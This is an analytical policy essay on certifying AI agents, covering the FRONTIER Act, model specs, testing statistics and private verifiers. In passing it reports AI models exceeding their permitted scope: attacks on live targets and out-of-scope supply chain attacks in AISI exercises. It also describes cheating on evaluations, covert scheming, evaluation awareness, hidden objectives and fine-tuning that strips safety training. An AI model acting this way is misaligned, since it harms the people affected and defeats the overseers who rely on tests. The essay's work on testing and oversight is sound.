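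An assessor could at least publish the figures behind a verdict. MIRI, a research institute that considers disaster the most likely outcome of superintelligence, asks developers for something similar. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites any AI company that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to state its estimate as a number, so that others can criticise it. Precise numbers might suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but they would show whether two assessors disagree about the risk or about the benefits.

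The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a different objection, that the bill leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis when they decide whether to release a high-risk model. The bill's text partly supports this reading. A developer's framework must explain how the developer decides on release, and the IVO must report on the developer at least every six months, but the bill doesn't require an IVO's verdict before each release.

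### Who decides what the model may do

Both checks in the bill concern catastrophic risk, so neither would set the everyday limits on Heron. The user sets the folder limit, and in Salvador's scheme the regulator might add the permitted rate of one breach in 1,000 tasks. The developer sets many other rules, such as whether Heron may delete temporary files it has created elsewhere, and what it should do if a document in the folder contains an instruction to upload everything to a website. A tester can't count breaches until somebody has settled such cases.

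Some developers publish a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave in important situations. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could require every large developer to have an up-to-date, public spec for each model it offers to the public. The developer could use one spec for all its models, as some already do, or write several, so regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and another begins.

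Their suggestion requires disclosure, not approval. The FRONTIER Act requires less detail. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended use and any general restrictions. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but the bill does not provide for an official or an IVO to approve a behaviour specification. Salvador's scheme goes further by having the regulator lead the writing of the requirements.

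If nobody outside the developer approves the spec, the developer can improve a poor record by changing the spec. Suppose Heron often leaves backup copies in a second folder. The developer could retrain it, or could add a line to the spec permitting backups, so that the same behaviour no longer counted as a breach. Customers might well prefer the backups, but they would need to know the rule had changed before comparing this year's breach rate with last year's. The FRONTIER Act would make a large developer publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to its safety framework, but it has no matching duty for a model spec.

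An outside official who approved a model spec could be influencing speech, because a spec may cover what a model says about politics or religion as well as what it does with files. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation has enough procedural safeguards for developers even if the First Amendment protects language models. A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by approving only limits on actions, such as which files an agent may alter or when it must ask a human.

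### What a change does to earlier tests

Even with a settled rule, test results describe only the version tested. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, has been studied more than most other changes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) summarises experiments in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. With as few as ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on safety tests. The models kept their general abilities, so a customer who checked only whether the model still did its job would not have noticed the change.

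Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two small open models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary datasets that included mathematics problems and computer code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several other studies with the same result and collects possible explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so later training easily disturbs it.

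These experiments mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether an agent respects a folder limit, so we can't use them to estimate how much fine-tuning would change Heron's breach rate. But given their results, it is unsafe to assume that the old rate still applies. Combining parts that have each passed a test is also risky. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters (small sets of extra parameters that a developer can attach to a model) may remove the conditions under which each one seemed safe.

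A system can also behave differently even when its weights stay the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such changes to stored memory, rules about tools, and workflows, and recommends testing the exact configuration that users will get. If Heron gains an email tool, it could send a confidential report to a stranger without altering any file outside the folder, so the original test would record no breach. If a new system prompt requires Heron to finish every task without asking for help, it can no longer stay within its limits by asking.

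Longer autonomy can change the risk of a breach even if the model and tools stay the same. Suppose Heron's certificate is based on tasks of 20 steps, and 1 in 1,000 of these tasks includes a breach. If every step carries the same independent risk, a task of 200 steps would have about a 1% chance of a breach, ten times the certified rate. The risk per step might also rise as the agent loses track of an early instruction, or fall if it learns from its mistakes, so measuring the risk would require tests with long tasks.

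Replacing the model altogether is the largest change. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, scored by a panel of four judges. The rate of misbehaviour, the benchmark's main measure, fell in five families and rose in four. Most of these differences were small enough to be chance. The only two clear changes were increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. In three other families the newer model did less severe harm, although its rate of misbehaviour had not clearly changed. Forty scenarios are a small sample, but the results are enough to reject carrying a certificate over from one model to its successor.

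### Deciding when a certificate lapses

Developers alter their systems constantly, so cancelling the certificate after every change would be unworkable, and a law needs to specify which changes matter. The FRONTIER Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if it significantly alters how a developer deploys a model and makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a new feature and allowing customers to fine-tune the model.

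The definition is nearly circular, since a developer has to know whether a change calls for an assessment to know whether the change is substantial. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to issue more specific criteria, and each large developer would describe its own process for deciding. The definition also concerns how a developer deploys a model, so further training might fall outside it unless the result counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that nobody has a good test for what counts as new.

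A developer that makes a substantial change must publish a report on it, including any risk assessments, before or at release, but doesn't need new permission. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of a very large developer, and an IVO that concludes that one of its earlier favourable findings is "no longer valid" must report this within seven days. An emergency order against a dangerous model automatically extends to versions that anyone makes by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model, unless the order provides otherwise. The bill has no comparable rule on whether a favourable finding extends to such versions.

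Older industries have more developed rules. US aviation law treats a change to an approved aircraft design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or other features that matter for airworthiness. Other changes are major and need closer review, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new type certificate. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a medical device manufacturer's plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

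A plan of that kind would suit Heron. It could let the developer reword the system prompt as long as a new round of folder tests stays within the permitted rate, but require a new application before Heron gets an email tool. It would work less well for retraining, because the developer can't list in advance everything that retraining might alter.

Certifiers would also need to know which tests a change affects. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots that revise their own learning methods, proposes recording every check and the component versions it covered. When a component changes, the checks that depend on it become stale. For Heron, a new prompt would make the behaviour tests stale but not the inspection of the data centre's locks.

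A statistic in *RADE* (2026) could help to reveal changes in behaviour. The tester gives the same requests to the old and new versions and records the type of outcome each time, such as answering, declining, asking a human or taking an action. The drift is the probability that the two outcomes differ:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t and g_{t+1} give the outcomes that the old and new versions choose. If 30 of 2,000 requests lead to different outcomes, the estimated drift is 1.5%, and the tester can inspect those 30. Some of the differences may be improvements. Because models are partly random, the tester should also compare the old version with itself. The statistic can miss a serious change in a case like Heron's. If the old version moved a file inside the folder and the new version deletes one outside it, both count as taking an action, so the measured drift is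 zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content separately and adding fresh requests to the fixed set.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose including drift among the triggers for disclosure or new tests, alongside new capabilities and changes to components. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, a connection through which other software can use a model. Seven published numerical safety results and all nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety report. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same from May 2024 while DeepSeek replaced the model behind it several times. The study relied on public evidence, so the companies may have better internal records. It also relied on a single scorer, whose work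 a second author checked.

Aviation deals with this through a second approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that a production certificate lets a manufacturer make copies of a design that already has a type certificate. A certificate for Heron would need equivalents of both, because a sound test of version 4 is of little use to a customer who is unknowingly running version 5.

Frequent recertification has a statistical cost as well. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that a limit on risk for one round of updates is not a lifetime guarantee. If V_k is a safety violation in round k and δ_k is the most that its probability could be, then

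Pr(V_1 or V_2 or … or V_K) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K

With twelve monthly updates and a limit of 1% for each, a certifier can guarantee only that the chance of at least one violation in the year is no more than 12%. To keep the yearly figure below 1%, the certifier has to demand much stronger evidence for each update or allow fewer updates. The developer must also keep the certifier's tests separate from those it uses to choose between possible updates. Otherwise it may choose an update partly because that update happened to do well on the certifier's tests.

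Customers can alter a model too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and for a company that modifies the model later. One workable rule would be that the developer's certificate lists the changes customers may make and lapses for any customer who goes beyond them. That customer would then have to test the altered system or use it without a certificate.

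## How much testing would a claim of reliable behaviour need?

A certifier who tests Heron, or a customer who retests it after changing it, has to decide how many tasks to give it. The number depends mainly on the breach rate they want to rule out and on how many breaches they see. It is practical for an everyday limit like Heron's, but far too large when the breach to be ruled out is a catastrophe.

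### Counting tasks without a breach

Suppose Heron breaches its folder limit with probability p on each task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without a breach is (1 − p)^n. The tester needs a run so long that a system with a breach rate of p or worse would rarely survive it. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, then

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

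For small p, this is close to 3/p. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995 clean tasks, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956.

After such a run, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below the limit, meaning that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that Heron is below the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

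Each breach raises the number of tasks needed for the same claim:

| Breaches seen | To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 | about 30 million |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 | about 47 million |
| 2 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 | about 63 million |

Heron's developer reported two breaches in 4,000 tasks. That measured rate of 1 in 2,000 is half the regulator's limit, but the test was too small to support the claim. With two breaches, the developer needed about 6,300 tasks. The regulator's own test found nine breaches in 2,000 tasks, which leaves much less doubt that Heron exceeds the limit. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, only about one in 4,000 tests of that size would produce nine or more breaches.

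A test that allows no breaches will also fail some good systems. A version of Heron that breached the limit once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the permitted rate, would have about a 26% chance of at least one breach in 2,995 tasks. Its developer could agree with the regulator on a longer test that allows one or two breaches. They should do so before testing starts, because a tester who keeps adding tasks until the results look good enough to pass will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

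A low breach rate can still mean many breaches. If customers give an agent 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average of 1,000 breaches a day. To keep the average to one a day, the developer would need a rate of 1 in 10 million, and about 30 million test tasks without a breach to support a claim of that rate.

Long tasks make testing expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives costs for a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models had to break into a simulated company network. The median run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $500,000 and 29,956 would cost about $5 million, which a frontier developer can afford. Thirty million runs would cost about $5 billion.

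### Repeats of the same scenario

These figures assume that each task is an independent trial. But testers often write a few hundred scenarios and produce many variants of each by changing names, file types or wording. If Heron handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the later variants add less information.

Statisticians measure the loss with a "design effect". If each scenario has m variants and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the number of trials shrinks by a factor of

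1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a developer runs 100 variants of each of 300 scenarios, for 30,000 trials in total, and results within each scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The factor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 30,000 trials count as about 594 independent trials. If Heron passes them all, the developer can claim a breach rate below about 1 in 200, instead of 1 in 10,000. The formula comes from surveys and gives only an approximation here, but the size of the loss is realistic.

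The remedy is to write more scenarios. With 3,000 scenarios and ten variants of each, the same 30,000 trials would count as about 5,450 independent trials and support a claim of about 1 in 1,800. Scenarios take more work to write than variants, so a developer that advertises its total number of trials may have written too few scenarios. The correlation between variants of a scenario is also hard to check, because a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster. The tester would have to estimate it from earlier versions of the model that did fail.

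A large number of runs can still be a narrow test, as an incident at AISI shows. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The overall rate of about 8% therefore doesn't describe any particular model, and because every run used the same challenge, it is weak evidence of how these models behave on other tasks.

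### Software too reliable to test

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

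In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10^10 hours. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

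They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the improvement and extending the curve. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later improvement takes more testing than the one before.

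Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derive

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. An observer could start with more confidence because the developer has a good record, but Littlewood and Strigini find that this adds little. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, they put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with eight good models behind it would get 90% for the ninth, and only if the ninth were really similar to the others.

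These results are less restrictive for an office agent. Flight software handles many inputs every second, but Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible for a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. A developer can also run thousands of copies of Heron at once, while builders of fault-tolerant aircraft systems could rarely afford more than ten. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheaper computing had made far more testing possible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, although other writers often credit them with one.

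More computing doesn't resolve other doubts, such as whether the tester can trust the scoring. If Heron's scoring program misses one breach in five, the tester needs about 3,750 clean tasks instead of 2,995, and must know the miss rate to calculate that number. The problem is worse if the agent deceives the scorer. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

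The old conclusion still holds in full for catastrophic risk. Suppose a society would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and people use the system 10 million times a day. The system could then cause a catastrophe in at most about 3 in 10 trillion uses, and a tester would need about 11 trillion trials without a catastrophe to support that rate. At one cent each, the trials would cost about $110 billion. The tester would also have to be able to recognise a catastrophe in a simulation.

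### When the test differs from use

Even with enough trials, the calculation holds only if test tasks are drawn from the same mix as real ones and the system behaves the same way on both. Both assumptions are hard to justify for AI models.

The most common problem is that a system is used in conditions that differ from those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even an operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Language models can be sensitive to trivial differences. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after small changes to the prompt's format.

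Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, gave conflicting results on whether it was an improvement. OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found it better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI tested Astra before its release in simulated security exercises, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

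Both results can be right because routine coding offers few occasions for such an attack, while AISI built its exercises to look for one. When AISI stated the permitted scope more precisely in the instructions, Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally. The 29.2% rate applies to one set of instructions with the filters off, so it is not an estimate of the rate customers would see.

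Help Net Security gives the rates but not the number of runs, which matters most for the result of zero. If AISI had done 50 runs with GPT-5.5, for example, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, close to the rate measured for Sol.

Adversaries create a different problem because they choose their inputs. A breach rate for ordinary office tasks is an average over what ordinary users ask. An attacker looks for the one document or phrase that makes Heron misbehave, and can try again after each failure. If one malicious attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 29,956 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need the same number of trials without a breach to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even if that rate is acceptable for ordinary use, customers may still be at risk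 from an attacker who automates the attempts.

Developers can also spoil a test by training against it. If Heron fails 20 tasks and the developer trains it on those tasks, a clean second attempt shows that Heron has learned the answers. Only fresh tasks can show whether it has also learned the general rule. Choosing among versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each bad enough that it has only a 5% chance of passing. There is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer will submit a version that did.

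Evaluation awareness is the hardest of these problems to correct. Suppose Heron recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and never breaches the limit in those. The measured breach rate would be a tenth of the rate in real use, so a result of 1 in 1,000 would mean a true rate of 1 in 100.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the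 tests.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from records of real use, although they still list evaluation awareness as a limitation. Realism is hard to maintain as models improve. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, despite initial countermeasures. AISI also names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result. Such awareness may make a model look safer than it is, but it may also make it look less safe, since a model that thinks nothing is real may take liberties it would otherwise avoid.

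### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl think a statistical certificate can work despite such difficulties. They criticise the EU AI Act and similar rules for requiring acceptable risk without setting a numerical limit or a way to check that a system meets it. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. A tester would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass only if that bound was no higher than δ.

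This means the value judgement is made in public, before the measurement. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for getting around. Anyone can repeat the test against the same δ and overturn the certificate. The FRONTIER Act sets no maximum failure rate, so an assessor has nothing as definite to check.

Their statistical tools are less convincing. One, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, such as a photograph. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

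The two authors illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow the aviation limit of 10^-9 per hour and divide it among three causes of failure (glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise), weighted by how often each occurs:

w₁ × P(failure given glare) + w₂ × P(failure given scratches) + w₃ × P(failure given noise) ≤ δ

A regulator could use such a budget to see which cause needs the most work. But the case study contains no test data, sample size or measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave testing a real system to future work.

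Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error with few assumptions, but it is very cautious. Using it to certify a failure rate of at most 10^-9 with 99% confidence would take about ln(100)/(2δ²) images, where δ = 10^-9. That is 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if the system never failed, and testing them at a million per second would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures, as in Heron's test, would require about 4.6 billion images without a failure. A computer could process that many, but someone would have to find billions of distinct street scenes.

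The limit is also per hour, whereas the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any single mistake counts as a failure, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times stricter. gRoMA also starts from images that the network has already classified correctly. It measures whether the network's answer stays correct when glare or noise is added, so a system that misses one pedestrian in 100 on a clear day could still do well.

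RoMA's estimates have come within 1% of exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons. In a test with typing errors in text, RoMA estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That accuracy is impressive for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than Heron's permitted breach rate of 0.1%, and more than a million times larger than 10^-9. Levy and Perl report that scores from language models often fail the bell-curve check under typing errors, which removes the formal guarantee. They also exclude deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range.

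The two-stage structure doesn't depend on RoMA, however. For Heron, a regulator could set the acceptable breach rate at 1 in 1,000 and describe the mix of office tasks, and the tester could then count breaches in a fresh sample of those tasks. A competent laboratory could issue such a certificate now, though it would be a modest one.

### Claims that a count cannot support

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly ask for things behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model that has none, so even a very long record cannot distinguish between them.

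They accept behavioural tests for bounded claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability or treats two groups of people equally. Heron's folder limit is a claim of this kind, and Levy and Perl restrict their certificate to stated inputs. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The dispute is over how much weight a clean record deserves when the claim is about what a model would do if it stopped hiding.

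The argument holds only if the model conceals perfectly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of independent tests. After 300 clean tests, the assessor's estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If such a model would never reveal its objective, the estimate should stay at 10%. A clean record can therefore be good evidence, but its strength depends on how well the model can recognise tests and control its behaviour, and both abilities may grow with each new model.

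Behavioural tests are much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. AISI found Astra's out-of-scope attacks before the model's release, without needing to examine its internals. AISI says that earlier incidents helped it know what to look for, and that finding new kinds of failure remains an "urgent and open technical question".

Governments may demand less than Seth and Sankarapu suppose. Their review covered 21 laws, guidelines and other documents, but they checked only four against the original texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also had to judge what level of access each document implied. Many such rules call for documents or a reasonable process, not proof that a model has no hidden objective. But an official assessing a model's catastrophic risk still needs some view on whether the model would behave differently outside the laboratory, even if the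 law never mentions hidden objectives.

### Evidence from inside the model

White-box evidence comes from examining a model's internal computations as well as its answers. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers cited by Seth and Sankarapu used probes to separate honest from deceptive answers in staged scenarios. The probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones.

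Those figures look less decisive when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches nearly all of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in 100 is deceptive. The probe could still help decide which answers a human should examine, but it could not certify a model on its own. A probe that works on deception staged by researchers may also miss kinds of deception they have never seen.

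Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of evidence. A probe would look for the pattern, an experiment would alter the model's internal activity to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison with the model before safety training would show when the pattern appeared. An independent checker would repeat the work on secure hardware, compare the results with minimum scores set in advance, and publish the results even if they fell short. They think the simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

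Seth and Sankarapu's pilot is also limited to claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a checker must be able to score on a separate set of examples. Their example, refusing to help with biological weapons, is a bounded claim about behaviour. The absence of hidden objectives would be much harder to put in this form. The pilot could therefore strengthen claims that tests already support fairly well before it helped with claims that tests cannot support. They accept that if the methods prove unreliable, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

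### What safety cases and proofs can add

A safety case is useful here because the developer must connect the test result to the claim. Heron's developer would have to argue that the test tasks resemble customers' work, that the scoring program detects breaches, that Heron doesn't behave better when it detects a test, and that the version tested is the one on sale. The 2,995 tasks completed without a breach don't support any of these statements. An assessor can challenge each one separately, which is harder to do with a single pass mark.

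Writing the argument out also shows where more testing would be wasted. If an assessor is 90% sure that Heron's test resembles real use, and regards the test as worthless if it doesn't, evidence from a million more tasks of the same kind could not make the assessor more than 90% sure of the claim. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if they were starting again, they would emphasise this kind of doubt much more. In their original paper, they warned against expecting too much from combining evidence, because a good development record followed by a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

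A formal proof can establish that a program obeys a rule for every possible input. This has worked only for small neural networks, and nobody can prove in this way that a frontier model will follow an instruction. Levy and Perl report that researchers have proved properties of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, but that the computation becomes unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons.

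The program that blocks Heron from changing files outside its folder is a much better candidate for proof. It is ordinary software and could be short, so a developer might prove that it rejects every request to write elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini name two weaknesses of such proofs. The proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, not to the customer's actual computer. If the description leaves out shortcuts that lead from the folder to another disk, Heron could still delete files on that disk even if the proof has no mistakes.

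Even an imperfect proof supports a claim that tests can't, about the chance that a program contains no relevant fault. Littlewood and Strigini call this the "probability of perfection". If an assessor is 99% sure that the block is perfect, the chance of getting through 10 million tasks without a breach is at least 99%, and so is the chance of getting through 20 million. With a breach rate of 1 in 10,000, customers would expect 1,000 breaches in the first 10 million tasks.

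Without a proof, a developer might multiply the failure rates, but this works only if the failures are independent. If they are, and Heron attempts a breach once in 1,000 tasks and the block fails once in 1,000 attempts, the result is one breach in a million tasks. In experiments, separately written versions of the same program often failed on the same difficult inputs. An agent that looks for a way around the block would make the failures even more correlated, because its attempts would concentrate where the block is weakest. AISI similarly warns that closed test environments and monitoring may become less dependable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The developer would therefore have to test the block against an agent that is trying to defeat it, and repeat the test when the agent becomes more capable.

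## How would the state license private verifiers?

A government that wants an independent check on AI developers can employ testers itself, or it can license and supervise private organisations that do the testing. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the second arrangement a regulatory market. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a tolerable level of risk, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete for clients and choose their own methods. If one gets poor results, the government can take away its licence.

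The arrangement appeals to people who doubt that an agency could hire enough AI specialists or revise its tests fast enough. A private firm can pay specialists more and can change a test without waiting for a new regulation. But its clients are the companies it checks. A developer that can choose among five verifiers has a reason to pick the one most likely to approve its model, so a strict verifier may lose clients. Any law on private verifiers therefore needs a way to stop them from competing on leniency.

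### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a statute that would let the government authorise and oversee as many private bodies as it saw fit. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a "heightened standard of care" and certify it. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, when the harm came from customers misusing its models. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes independent verification.

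Suppose Heron's developer is certified, and a customer uses Heron to steal a rival firm's records. The rival could sue the customer but not the developer. If Heron instead broke its folder limit during an ordinary task and deleted the accounts, this protection would not apply, because nobody had misused Heron. The developer would therefore still have the usual legal reasons to prevent such breaches.

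Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year, and notes that companies update their models almost weekly. He also thinks nobody will find a perfect way to control these systems, so he would rather have several bodies try different standards and ways of checking than one agency commit to a single approach. The bodies might examine, for example, how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, or how the company monitors for illicit requests. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

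People harmed by misuse would bear the losses under this arrangement, since the misuser may have no money to compensate them. Ball offers them prevention in place of some of their right to compensation, and whether they benefit depends on how much harm the heightened standard prevents. He would limit the protection to tort claims, leaving civil rights and consumer protection law in force, but would let legislators extend both the standard and the protection to matters such as algorithmic bias.

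Developers could have an incentive to choose lax verifiers. Suppose Heron's developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $40 million a year. A strict verifier would require safeguards costing $30 million a year, and a lax one would require safeguards costing $5 million. If either certificate fully protects the developer from those lawsuits, it saves $10 million a year with the strict verifier and $35 million with the lax one, so it will choose the lax one.

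Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government's power over the verifiers is the natural starting point for one. Suppose that a developer loses its protection for the year whenever the government withdraws its verifier's authorisation. If p is the chance of that happening to the lax verifier, the developer's expected gain from choosing it is

40 × (1 − p) − 5 million dollars

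This falls below the $10 million from the strict verifier only when p is more than 62.5%, so the government would have to catch lax verifiers more often than not, and quickly. Fining the developer, or revoking its protection for earlier years as well, would lower that threshold.

The scheme is voluntary, which also limits how strict verifiers can be. If a verifier demanded $50 million of safeguards from this developer, the developer would do better to leave and face the lawsuits. A developer that thinks courts would rarely hold it responsible for its customers' misuse has even less reason to join. Ball accepts that his scheme would have to compete with the status quo, and argues that "a modicum of order" is a more realistic aim than complete control.

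### Three sizes of developer

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, makes outside checks compulsory and gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI spending over the same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
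| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above; retain a licensed IVO |

A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on a frontier model but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need no outside check. That is an odd result for a bill about catastrophic risk, since a model can be dangerous without paying customers. The Under Secretary of Commerce could raise both thresholds but not lower them.

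Annual compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a developer first counted as large, whichever came later. The bill forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

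The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill doesn't define substantial compliance, so if Heron's framework promised 100 test tasks and the developer ran 96, the auditor would have to decide whether that was close enough.

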